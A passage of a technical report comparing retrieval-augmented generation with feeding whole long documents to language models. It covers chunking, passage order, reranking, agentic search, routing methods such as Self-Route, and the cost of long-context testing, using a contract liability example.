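The usual way to handle cuts in awkward places is to overlap the passages. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham et al., 2026) describes a search system for agents that uses passages of up to 1,024 tokens and starts a new one every 768. A sentence split by one cut will usually appear whole in the neighbouring passage, but the system has to store and search about a third more passages. Overlap doesn't help when a passage is missing a heading from several pages back.

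Chunks can also lack any sign of which document they came from. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions about scientific papers that identified the paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Most paragraphs of a paper don't mention its author. In a search across about 280 papers, the top ten paragraphs contained all the evidence for 48% of questions. That rose to 60% when the question described the paper's subject at greater length. Questions that name a supplier will pose the same problem for the contract system, because clause 12 probably calls that company "the Supplier".

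Restoring context to retrieved paragraphs may help the model. Banerjee and colleagues grouped the paragraphs under the title and abstract of the paper they came from, kept them in their original order, and marked the gaps. On the 38 answerable questions, four of five models scored 4 to 9 points higher with this format than with a plain list, while the fifth, Sonnet 4.5, scored 4 points lower. The sample is too small to show that the format helps, but the idea is worth trying.

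### Passage order

Retrievers usually return passages in order of similarity to the question. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared this with document order, which keeps the same passages in the order they had in the source. GPT-4o answered 229 multiple-choice questions on documents averaging 184,000 tokens.

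| Tokens of passages | Similarity order (%) | Document order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 |

Chunk order made no real difference at 1,500 tokens but a 5-point difference at 30,000. The chunks were at most 100 tokens long, so a 30,000-token prompt in similarity order contains at least 300 pieces of the document, out of their original order.

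A second dataset, QuALITY, has 2,086 questions on texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens and isolates the effect of order even better. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, nearly the whole text fits, so the two prompts differ mainly in order. GPT-4o scored 90.4% with document order and 85.9% with similarity order. A packing step that reorders the text can therefore lower accuracy without dropping evidence or adding tokens.

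For the liability question, document order would put clause 12 before the schedule that overrides it, and any retrieved heading above its text. Reordering the passages is easy within one contract. If they come from several contracts, the pipeline should also keep each contract's passages together.

The best amount of text also depended on which model read it. GPT-4o did best at 30,000 tokens, though it answered only about three fewer questions correctly at 40,000. The smaller GPT-4o-mini peaked at 84.1% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 81.6% at 40,000. A company that switches to a cheaper reader model may also need to change k.

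Jin and colleagues suggest reordering the retrieved passages so that the highest-ranked are at the beginning and end and the lowest-ranked are in the middle. This made almost no difference for short lists but consistently helped two open models with long ones. It works because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a prompt, a problem that is much smaller in recent models.

### Reranking

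A reranker that only reorders the same k passages can't raise R unless packing would otherwise cut the evidence from the end of the list. In Muthyam's tests, reranking made almost no difference. But his reranker scored chunks nearly the same way as the search, so the result is weak evidence about rerankers in general.

Reranking helps more when the reranker chooses from a long list. Vuong and colleagues built a system that retrieves 300 passages, then uses a second model to compare each one with the question token by token and keep ten. It sends the agent only the best-matching segment of each passage, roughly 100 tokens, so ten results take up around 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000. The agent can ask for more of any document it has already seen. They report higher accuracy and more complete evidence than two rival systems with all three agent models they tried.

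Their reranker also takes at most one passage per document when enough documents are available. In a search across thousands of contracts, it could return clause 12 of a contract but leave out Schedule 7. A correct answer would then depend on the agent requesting more of that contract.

### Contexts that grow with every search

With an agent, context length also depends on the number of searches, which varies enormously with the question, so a team can't choose a single length for testing. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports that two agentic systems read 5,015 and 7,161 retrieved tokens per question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of much harder research questions (*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, 2026). Each search returned five snippets of up to 512 tokens. Depending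 on the agent, the median run made 14 to 33 searches and ended with 52,000 to 86,000 tokens in the context.

Across the six agents, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of evidence found (0.99) but only weakly with the size of the final context (0.16). GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, and the shortest median context. Six agents are too few for firm conclusions, and they differ in much more than context length. Still, for five of them, most failures were runs that never found a document with the answer. Length did clearly hurt Tongyi DeepResearch, which gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because its context overflowed.

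Within a single model, longer runs are more likely to fail. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of four models dropped sharply as runs got longer. The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. But hard questions also cause long runs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports 88% accuracy on BrowseComp for runs of up to 25 steps and below 30% for runs of more than 50, even though its system keeps notes outside the context and only the current step inside it. A growing context can hardly explain such a large drop in that system, so the difficulty of the questions probably does.

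Xia and colleagues got better evidence by deleting old search results during a run. When they kept only the results from the latest three turns, GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 65.6% to 80.2%, and Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 72.0% to 78.3%. Telling the models to keep searching, without deleting anything, barely changed how often they gave up or gave an unsure wrong answer, so the old results themselves seem to have done some harm. But GLM-4.7 made nearly twice as many tool calls with the shorter context, so some of its gain probably came from finding more evidence. Deletion is risky for the liability question because clause 12 could be gone by the time the agent finds the exception to it.

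Adding less text in the first place may be safer. The system in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) fetches selected sections of documents. On three collections, it was 0.7 to 3.1 points more accurate than the best conventional set-up and used 21% to 51% fewer tokens. Stopping the search earlier can also help. *AutoSearch* (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B perform a fixed number of searches and found that one was nearly enough for simple questions. On multi-hop questions, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. For the liability question, one search might find clause 12, and a second, for exceptions to clause 12, might find Schedule 7. Ten more searches would add about 51,000 tokens without adding any evidence.

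## Does retrieval beat giving the model the whole document?

Recent models usually answer more questions correctly when given the whole text than when given retrieved passages, provided the text fits in the window. Researchers have tested this by asking the same model the same questions both ways. How well the reader handles long input therefore still matters, even though a retriever can cut the 150,000-token contract down to 5,120 tokens.

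### Full-length novels

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, asked 12 models 1,124 questions about 103 novels, most of them over 100,000 tokens long. They compared three routes:

- In simple retrieval, one search returns three chunks of 512 tokens, about 1,500 tokens in all.
- In agentic retrieval, the model writes its own queries and can search up to eight times, which gives it at most 12,300 tokens.
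- In whole-text reading, the entire novel goes into the prompt.

Across all questions, whole-text reading averaged 27.7%, compared with 48.1% for simple retrieval and 55.8% for agentic retrieval. But every book that exceeded a model's window counted as a failure for whole-text reading, so the 27.7% mostly reflects window sizes. On books that fit, whole-text reading averaged 62.4%, agentic retrieval 58.0% and simple retrieval 51.5%. The table shows some of these results, which can be compared across a row but not down a column because models with smaller windows answered questions about shorter books.

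| Model | Window | Simple retrieval (%) | Agentic retrieval (%) | Whole text (%) | Whole-text answers in the wrong format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1M | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 200K | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 200K | 51.4 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 26.2 |
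| o1 | 200K | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 31.1 |

Whole-text reading beat agentic retrieval in 8 of the 14 set-ups where any of the books fit in the model's context window. In five of the six where it lost, between 12% and 31% of answers were in the wrong format, and the scoring program presumably marked them wrong. The formatting instruction came before the novel, up to 200,000 tokens before the model had to follow it. Among correctly formatted answers, o1 got 75% right, well above its score with agentic retrieval. The formatting errors are a real failure on long input, but repeating the instruction after the text might prevent many of them.

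All three routes were less accurate on longer books. Accuracy was higher on books under 128,000 tokens than on the full set, by 6.8 points for simple retrieval, 6.3 for whole-text reading and 5.5 for agentic retrieval. Agentic retrieval declined least, but the three drops are too similar to rank the routes with confidence.

Simple retrieval did worse on longer books even though the prompt stayed at about 1,500 tokens, so the reader's sensitivity to length can't explain the decline. A likelier cause is that the retriever had to choose three chunks from about 200 in a 100,000-token novel, but from about 2,000 in a million-token one. If so, retrieval moved the length problem from the reader to the retriever. Questions about longer books may also have been harder.

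When given the whole book, Gemini 2.5 Pro was equally accurate at every book length, while the other models with million-token windows became less accurate as books got longer. For a model whose accuracy doesn't fall with length, this kind of simple or agentic retrieval saves money but produces many fewer correct answers.

However, the retrieval set-ups were weak. Banerjee and colleagues found that reader models kept improving as they were given more chunks, up to 200, and simple retrieval here used three. A better pipeline might close much of the gap. But Du, Hu and colleagues generated their questions partly from passages that a search had found, which should have helped retrieval.

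### Safety manuals, with newer models

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, made the same comparison on material closer to a company's own files. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano 162 questions about the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. The whole-text prompts contained all three manuals.

GPT-5.4 mini answered 75.9% of questions correctly with the whole text, 67.3% with embedding search and 62.4% with keyword search. GPT-5.4 nano answered 70.4%, 63.6% and 59.3% correctly. The whole text beat embedding search by only 14 questions for mini and 11 for nano, so neither result is conclusive alone, but both favor the whole text, as the novel results did. Reading the whole text cost 26 times as much per question, averaged over the two models. The ratio would be similar for the contract, since 150,000 tokens is 29 times 5,120.

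### When the document doesn't fit

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions built from legal cases, annual reports, game records and computer code, with documents averaging 256,000 tokens. Retrieval generally lowered scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.3% with four 512-token chunks, 24.7% with 128 chunks and 26.3% without retrieval. GLM-4-9B scored 10.8%, 21.8% and 26.2% in the same three conditions.

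Only these two small models were tested with retrieval, and both did badly on the tasks. Many of the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. On the legal tasks, picking the top result of a keyword search scored 41.9%, higher than either model scored with the full text. The experiment therefore shows that a few chunks weren't enough, but it is weak evidence about whether retrieval or the whole document works better for a strong model.

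Retrieval did beat giving the model the whole document on inputs above 256,000 tokens when it supplied 64 or 128 chunks. However, both models have windows of 128,000 tokens, and the software cut the middle out of anything longer, which removed at least half of each of these documents. The whole-document approach was therefore also missing evidence, which the software had removed without regard to the question. A retriever can pick chunks from anywhere in the document, including the middle.

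In tests by He et al., Llama correctly answered 3 of 34 questions about specific financial figures with four chunks, 24 with 64 chunks and 21 without retrieval. Retrieving 64 chunks, or about 33,000 tokens of passages, therefore produced three more correct answers than using no retrieval. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that a small number of chunks may be enough for such questions.

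Another of their experiments suggests what perfect retrieval could achieve. They gave models either the full annual reports or only the figures and formulas needed for the answer.

| GPT-4.1, type of question | Full reports (%) | Only what is needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating one financial measure | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Following a trend over time | 48.0 | 87.0 |
| Comparing companies | 72.5 | 93.0 |

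He et al. write that performance mostly dropped with the minimal context, but their results show that it rose in 20 of 21 comparisons. Someone had already selected the figures in the minimal context, so no real retriever would gain this much. Still, GPT-4.1 was clearly less accurate with the full reports. Retrieval loses that potential gain when it leaves out figures the model needs.

### The balance shifted as readers improved

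Retrieval looked much better in 2023. In *Retrieval Meets Long Context Large Language Models*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) extended the context window of Llama2-70B and tested it on seven datasets with and without retrieval. Each retrieval prompt had five 300-word chunks.

| Llama2-70B window | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| 16,000 tokens | 36.8 | 37.2 |
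| 32,000 tokens | 37.4 | 39.6 |

A model with a 4,000-token window and retrieval did almost as well as one with a 16,000-token window and no retrieval. Much of the gain from retrieval at 4,000 tokens came from avoiding truncation, since the average document in every dataset was longer than that. But retrieval also helped on some texts that usually fit in the window. With a 32,000-token window, it raised the score on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions from 19.1 to 26.7, though it lowered the score on QuALITY's shorter texts from 73.8 to 69.6.

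By 2024, whether retrieval beat the whole document depended on the model. On 503 difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved chunks than with its full 128,000-token window. GPT-4o's best score with retrieval came with the largest amount of retrieved text and was still 0.6 points below its score without retrieval. A gap of 4.1 points is about 21 questions, so these results only suggest that the models differ.

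A similar pattern appears within one family of small models. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with giving the model the whole text on LaRA, a benchmark built for this purpose. Its figures imply that the whole text gave a strictly better answer on 18% of questions for Qwen3-1.7B and on 31% to 36% for the larger Qwen3-4B. Ties count in favour of retrieval because it costs less. The longer prompt therefore did not improve the answer to most questions, which suggests choosing a route for each question.

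### Trying retrieval first

Self-Route, a method from *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), chooses between retrieval and the whole document in two steps. The model first gets the question and five retrieved chunks, with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if they aren't enough. The system accepts the model's answer unless it is "unanswerable", in which case it sends the model the whole text.

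The table gives average scores over nine datasets and the tokens Self-Route used as a share of whole-text reading.

| Model | Retrieval | Whole text | Self-Route | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.3 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 39% |

With Self-Route, GPT-4o scored no lower than it did with the whole text and used 39% fewer tokens. Gemini saved more tokens but scored 3.3 points lower. The paper's text reports smaller gaps, such as 2.2 points for Gemini, because its averages exclude two datasets of questions about novels. Gemini's shortfall was greatest on the longest documents. On multiple-choice questions about novels, it scored 51.1% with retrieval, 76.9% with Self-Route and 85.6% with the whole text.

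The saving depends on how often the model asks for the whole text. If retrieved passages take r tokens, the document D tokens, and the model replies "unanswerable" to a share u of questions, the average number of tokens per question is

r + u · D.

For the contract, with u at 20%, the total is 5,120 + 0.2 × 150,000 = 35,120 tokens, or 23% of the cost of always sending the whole document. Raising r can save money if it lowers u enough. In tests with Gemini, total cost was lowest at five chunks. At 50 chunks, the retrieved passages were nearly as long as the documents, and Self-Route cost more than always sending the whole document.

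Self-Route's main weakness is that it relies on the model to detect when evidence is missing. SagaScale also let models decline to answer from the three retrieved chunks. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 61% of the questions and got 18% of those answers wrong, which is 11% of all questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered about 81% and got 40% of those wrong, or 32% of all questions. Self-Route would have accepted all of these wrong answers without giving the model the whole book.

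The liability question is a likely victim, because a model that sees only clause 12 has little reason to reply "unanswerable".

Overconfidence harms agentic retrieval for the same reason. Du, Hu and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. Suppose that after each search the model answers correctly with probability a, answers wrongly with probability e, and otherwise searches again. If the searches are independent and unlimited, it ends up right with probability

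a / (a + e).

With a at 0.3 and e at 0.1, the formula gives 75%. If e rises to 0.3, the result falls to 50%, because more wrong answers end the search early. Real searches aren't independent, but the formula may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.8% with one search and 40.3% when it could search repeatedly.

In a later test, Chen, Li and colleagues report that their own method, Pre-Route, beat Self-Route in both accuracy and efficiency. Pre-Route chooses a route before any search, using the question, the document's type and length, and a short opening extract. They wrote its routing guidelines using LaRA's training questions, so the test on LaRA favours their method, but they report that it also won on a second benchmark. A large Qwen model picked the better route 70% of the time with the guidelines and about 53% when asked to choose directly.

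Pre-Route avoids relying on a misleading passage, but the opening of a contract won't show that a schedule near the end overrides clause 12. The company could write a rule that gives the model the whole contract for every question about a liability cap. Writing that rule requires knowledge of how contracts work, which neither method is guaranteed to supply.

### Matching the route to the question

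Top-k selection loses different things depending on what the question needs.

| What the question needs | What top-k selection can miss | Route to try first |
|---|---|---|
| One local fact | A passage worded unlike the question | Retrieval |
| Several scattered facts | One of the facts, or a passage that matters only because of another | Whole text, or repeated searches if the reader handles length badly |
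| A count or summary | Everything after the first k passages | Each document or section in turn, then combine |
| Confirmation that something is absent | Any exception outside the k passages | Whole text, in sections if necessary |

Retrieval should find the answer when it is a single local fact. For example, the answer to "How many days' notice must the supplier give?" is probably in one clause that uses the word "notice", and the rest of the contract adds only cost and distractors. In the Self-Route experiments, GPT-4o scored 46.0 with retrieval and 44.5 with the whole text on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers.

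Retrieval can still fail when a question's wording differs from the document's. In one Self-Route experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to find a passkey hidden in irrelevant text. Retrieval scored 80.3% and whole-text reading 65.3%. When the question asked for the "special token" instead of the passkey, retrieval fell to 4.6%, while whole-text reading scored 69.3%. A team whose test questions copy the documents' wording will badly overestimate how well its retriever works.

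Retrieval is more likely to miss something when the answer depends on several scattered facts. If a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each needed passage, it has a 64% chance of finding two needed passages and only a 41% chance of finding four. In the Self-Route experiments, GPT-4o scored about 26 points lower with retrieval than with the whole document on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

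Retrieval can also fail when the right search depends on an earlier result. To find the nationality of a song's performer, for example, the system first has to identify the performer. The Self-Route researchers list this as a common reason for failure, along with questions that are vague, long and complex, or require an understanding of the whole text. Repeated searches can help. With agentic retrieval, at least one model answered 72.6% of the SagaScale questions that no model had answered with one search, though the rate for any single model may be lower.

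For the liability question, a second search could find the exception to clause 12, but the agent has to initiate that search. If the model is given the whole contract, the exception is already in its context.

Retrieval can miss evidence needed for a count or summary. If the company asks how many of its 40 supplier contracts have unlimited liability, ten retrieved chunks can include evidence from at most ten contracts. If 17 qualify, a system that counts only from those chunks will miss at least seven. Retrieving more chunks helps only if they come from more contracts.

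Giving the model the whole text removes that limit but leaves it with a difficult task. In Roig's tests, accuracy on questions that required combining several documents fell steeply as inputs grew. It is safer to ask the model the same question about each contract separately and add up the answers with ordinary software. Each prompt then contains only one contract, although every contract needs its own call. The model can similarly summarize a document one section at a time, but combining the summaries may lose connections between sections.

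Retrieval can't confirm that a contract lacks a particular clause. A search for clauses that lift the liability cap returns ten chunks whether or not such a clause exists. If none of the ten lifts the cap, the model can accurately report that the retrieved passages contain no such clause, but it would be guessing if it said the same of the whole contract, because it hasn't received the other 97%.

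Only a method that covers the whole contract can support the stronger answer, and even then the model may miss the clause. In Jain and Velingker's test, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse when it had to find all matches instead of any match. The model might also make up a clause, which some models do more often on long inputs. Checking the contract in overlapping sections keeps each prompt short, though some sections may need definitions and cross-references added.

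Self-Route is inefficient when a contract doesn't contain the answer. If the model correctly replies "unanswerable" to the retrieved passages, the system then sends it the whole contract. The model therefore has to process both prompts, and the second, longer one gives a model prone to fabrication another chance to make up an answer.

The liability question belongs partly in this category. To answer "twelve months' fees" safely, the system would have to rule out any clause elsewhere in the contract that removes the cap.

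### When retrieval lowers the risk

Retrieval lowers the risk from length when the model is much less accurate on the whole document than on a short prompt and the search reliably finds all the evidence. If the document exceeds the context window, retrieval is also better than truncation, provided the search returns enough passages, because truncation discards text whether or not it is relevant.

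Retrieval reduces the risk that the model will mishandle a long prompt, but it can miss necessary passages when the evidence is scattered, when the question concerns the whole document, or when a passage's wording doesn't reveal why it matters. The model may then give the wrong answer even if it handles the short prompt perfectly. For a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy on SagaScale held at every length, retrieval is a poor choice except for its lower cost.

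If the document fits in the context window, reading all of it makes R equal to 1, so the earlier formula for pipeline accuracy gives a break-even point. The invented pipeline answered 74.6% of questions correctly at its current k. Sending the whole contract would be more accurate only if the reader scored above 74.6% on the same questions at 150,000 tokens. The company can't tell which option is more accurate from its retrieval system's accuracy alone.

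## Is a separate length test worth its cost?

A length test measures how often the reader answers correctly at 150,000 tokens with all the evidence in its prompt, which the company does not yet know. Asking the reader 200 questions at each of four lengths (4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 150,000 tokens) would use 46.8 million tokens, or about $140 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Preparing the questions would cost much more. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to write each one and mark its evidence, the set takes 50 hours, or $5,000 at $100 an hour.

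The return on a separate length test depends on how likely it is to change a decision. Suppose the test costs about $5,000 and staff ask 10,000 questions a year, 1,000 of them with long prompts. If a different reader model were 25 percentage points more accurate on those 1,000, switching to it would prevent 250 wrong answers a year. If the test has a one-in-five chance of revealing this, it prevents 50 wrong answers on average, at about $100 each. If the chance is one in fifty, it prevents 5, at about $1,000 each. These numbers are invented, but most of the arguments for and against the test are about how likely it is to reveal a better model.

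### What ordinary testing can miss

Accuracy on short prompts can be a very poor guide to accuracy on long ones. Banerjee and colleagues planted a sentence in text from books, such as one saying that a character had been vegan for years, and asked which character can't eat brandade. The sentence doesn't mention brandade, so the model has to know that the dish contains fish. The table shows the number of right answers out of 16.

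| Model | 10,000 characters | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 6 | – |

At 50,000 characters, or about 12,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5 answered one fewer question correctly than GPT-5. At 200,000 characters, it answered half as many correctly as GPT-5. Sixteen questions is a small sample, but Sonnet scored between 6 and 11 at every length from 300,000 to 700,000 characters, so the drop is probably real. A company that compared the two models only on short prompts would have missed it. The company could have learned of it from published long-context scores, though scores on one task are a poor guide to performance on another.

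Wrong answers also read as well as right ones. A wrong answer such as "At most twelve months' fees, under clause 12" can pass a quick check because clause 12 does set that limit. Citations may not show what the answer missed. In a test where the answer depended on two planted sentences, Sonnet 4.5 cited one of them 65% of the time and the other 21%.

*RAG-X* (2026) reports a case study in medical question answering in which 49.2% of responses made effective use of retrieved evidence. Another 33.9% were "lucky guesses", meaning confident, correct-looking answers to questions where the search had missed the evidence. Together these make up 83% of responses, but the system's accuracy was 71%. If all the figures cover the same responses, about 12% looked right but were wrong.

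Users may never complain about fluent errors, which is a good reason to test against known answers before launch. But these errors can come from any stage of the pipeline, so they aren't a reason to choose a length test over any other kind.

A separate test is easier to justify when context length will change after launch. A team may raise k, or the supplier may add schedules to its contract. Length can also grow during a conversation. If the system keeps earlier passages and retrieves 5,120 tokens for each question, the prompt for the tenth question contains about 51,000 tokens of passages. An end-to-end test of single questions would not cover a prompt of that length.

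Instead of running a separate length test, the team can rerun its end-to-end test after each change, which works for a new value of k. But the end-to-end test covers long conversations only if the team includes them, and it can't forecast the effect of a change beforehand. With an accuracy–length curve, the team can estimate in advance how a 50,000-token prompt will affect the reader's accuracy. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the text in the test resembles the text the system will add.

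Finally, an average can hide the failure. Suppose 90% of questions have short prompts, which the system answers with 92% accuracy, and 10% have long ones, with 60% accuracy. Overall accuracy is

0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.828 + 0.060 = 0.888.

A company that requires 85% accuracy would approve this system at 88.8%. It would still approve the system if accuracy on long questions fell from 60% to 22%, because 0.828 + 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.85. Even at 60% accuracy, long questions are a tenth of the total but cause 36% of the errors, and they may well come from the largest contracts.

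Banerjee and colleagues found a case where two methods had similar average scores but performed differently on different types of question. They gave GPT-5 50 questions about scientific papers, with either eleven full papers or three paragraphs retrieved from them. It scored 0.48 out of 1 overall with the full papers and 0.46 with retrieval. On the 38 answerable questions, it scored 0.605 with the full papers and 0.500 with retrieval. On the 12 unanswerable ones, it scored 0.083 with the full papers and 0.333 with retrieval. When the search misses the right paragraph, a model tends to decline to answer, which is a mistake on an answerable question but earns full marks on an unanswerable one.

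### Is retrieval the real bottleneck?

The most direct objection to a length test is that it examines the wrong part of the system. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026) argues this from two main comparisons.

One uses 50 questions about news articles. In the retrieval condition, the search covered all 609 articles. In the other, the model received every article it needed plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt also asked for citations.

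| Model | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks | Needed articles plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 76 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 66 | 78 |

With ten chunks, or about 2,600 tokens, the models scored 26 to 34 points lower than with the articles. Increasing the number of chunks to 200 made the prompt about 20 times longer and closed most of that gap. On these questions, missing evidence did more harm than extra text, so a team that kept its prompts short to protect the model from long inputs would have lost accuracy.

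The gap doesn't measure how well the models read, though, because the retrieval system had to find the right articles among 609, while the other condition guaranteed that they were included. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a like-for-like comparison. They also tried only one search method in this experiment, without reranking or rewritten queries. No condition supplied only the needed facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much length or distractors lowered the scores. GPT-5 scored 86% at 58,000 tokens, but if it would have scored 95% at 1,000, then length or distractors lowered its score by 9 points.

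Sonnet 4.5's results suggest a reading problem. With all the needed articles in the prompt, it answered 68% of questions correctly when asked for just an answer and 82% when also asked for citations. The evidence was the same both times, so missing evidence can't explain the seven extra wrong answers it gave when it wasn't asked for citations.

The other comparison matches the amount of text. Banerjee and colleagues started with book text of up to a million characters and planted in it the sentences needed to answer the questions. A search program ranked every line by its similarity to the question. They kept just enough of the top-ranked lines to include all the evidence for every question. For the million-character text, that meant 920 of 5,671 lines, or 217,152 characters. They compared these lines with ordinary book text of the nearest available length, 200,000 characters, which contained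 the same evidence.

The next table shows accuracy with the retrieved lines minus accuracy with the book text, in percentage points.

| Model | 50,000 characters | 70,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | +31 | +22 | −25 | +28 | +9 |
| o3-mini | −12 | +12 | 0 | 0 | +9 |

GPT-5 did about equally well either way. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that, once the retrieved lines contain the evidence, the surrounding text adds little or nothing for this model. That is reasonable, but each score with retrieved lines appears to be based on only eight questions, so one answer moves it by 12.5 points. The six-point advantage for retrieved lines at 100,000 characters works out as 8 right out of 8 against 30 out of 32. The large swings for GPT-4o may also be mostly noise.

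More importantly, this comparison can't show whether length matters. Both prompts are about equally long, so a model that lost 20 points to length on each would also show a difference of zero. GPT-5's accuracy on long book text is better evidence that length hurts it little on this task. The choice of k also relied on knowing where the evidence was, and that information isn't available in real use.

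Other models had trouble even with all the evidence in the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 9 to 34 points lower with the retrieved lines than with ordinary book text of similar length. Banerjee and colleagues then used a reranker to reorder the same retrieved lines for four models, including GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Correct answers, totaled across all five lengths, rose from 114 to 137 out of 160. The prompts already contained all the evidence before the reordering, so the extra errors came from how the models read it. The paper's title fits GPT-5's results in these tests but is too strong for the other models.

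Studies of other systems disagree about which part fails most:

- *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traced 29 of 50 failures on multi-hop questions to incomplete retrieval, which had misled the model or left it guessing.
- *IRB* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when retrieval was wrong and recommends working on the retriever before the reader.
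- *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) attributes only 19% of errors to retrieval misses.
- *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B the correct passages, and 9% of its answers still contained unsupported facts or figures.

A company can't tell from these figures where its own system fails. Du and colleagues partly answer the bottleneck argument. The small open models they tested lost accuracy even on text the models could copy out perfectly, but GPT-4o lost little.

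The bottleneck can also move from retrieval to the reader as k increases. The invented pipeline from earlier retrieved all the evidence for 80% of questions at its current k and for 92% at a larger one. The reader's accuracy with that evidence fell from 92% to 85%. The table shows how much the system would gain from perfecting either part alone.

| | Current k | Larger k |
|---|---|---|
| System accuracy | 74.6% | 78.6% |
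| Gain if the search always found the evidence | 17.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Gain if the reader always used it correctly | 6.4 points | 13.8 points |

At the current k, retrieval is the bigger problem. Raising k is a sensible response, but the reader is then the bigger problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls optimizing only one part of a system a common failure. A team that tests only retrieval would see the larger k as purely an improvement.

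### Should the money go to retrieval tests instead?

For a system that depends on search, a retrieval test should usually come first. It needs no answers from the reader model, and the problems it finds can be simple to fix. When Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before computing their embeddings, the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. On answerable questions, scored out of 1, four of five readers then gained 0.10 to 0.13, and the fifth gained 0.03. In the million-character book text, a reranker needed 149 lines to cover all the evidence for the harder questions, compared with 920 for embedding search alone.

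But the two tests share their main expense. To find out whether the search returned clause 12 and the exception in Schedule 7, someone has to write the question and mark both passages. The length test reuses that question and those marks. Once the company has paid $5,000 for the labelled set, running it through the reader at four lengths adds about $140 plus some engineering time. So choosing between the tests makes sense only if the company can't afford the engineering, or if it sends whole contracts and has no retriever to test.

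The reader also still matters when retrieval improves. Even with titles added, all five readers scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower on the ten retrieved paragraphs than on the eleven full papers. Some evidence was still missing, and the readers no longer had the text around each paragraph.

### Short prompts, strong models and artificial padding

Many pipelines send only a few thousand tokens. A test at 100,000 tokens is a waste of money if the contract system sends ten chunks, starts afresh with every question and has a hard limit of 8,000 tokens. Dhara and Sheth found losses below 2,048 tokens, but many of their harder prompts probably lacked part of the evidence. An ordinary end-to-end test is enough for a system like this.

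The company should check the prompt lengths in its logs before relying on this exemption. The typical prompt may have 5,000 tokens while the longest has 60,000 because one user kept a conversation open all day. A hard limit on prompt length doesn't help if the software enforces it by cutting out evidence.

A strong reader may also lose almost nothing on long inputs, as GPT-5 did on book text. Several other recent models held up well in earlier tests. A length test of such a reader would most likely produce a flat curve. That result would still be somewhat useful, because the company could then raise k or send whole contracts with less worry. But if the company has no such plans and the model has done well on similar documents, the chance of learning something useful is closer to one in fifty than one in five.

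A separate length test is more worthwhile when the company switches reader models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6 on a published long-context test even though it was better at fixing software bugs. If the company has stored its test questions, checking a new model for a similar drop costs only the tokens.

The complaint that padded prompts are artificial is partly right. No retriever would assemble prompts like Dhara and Sheth's. Unrelated text can make a reader look safer than it is, though it could also make the reader look worse if the reader handles sudden changes of subject poorly.

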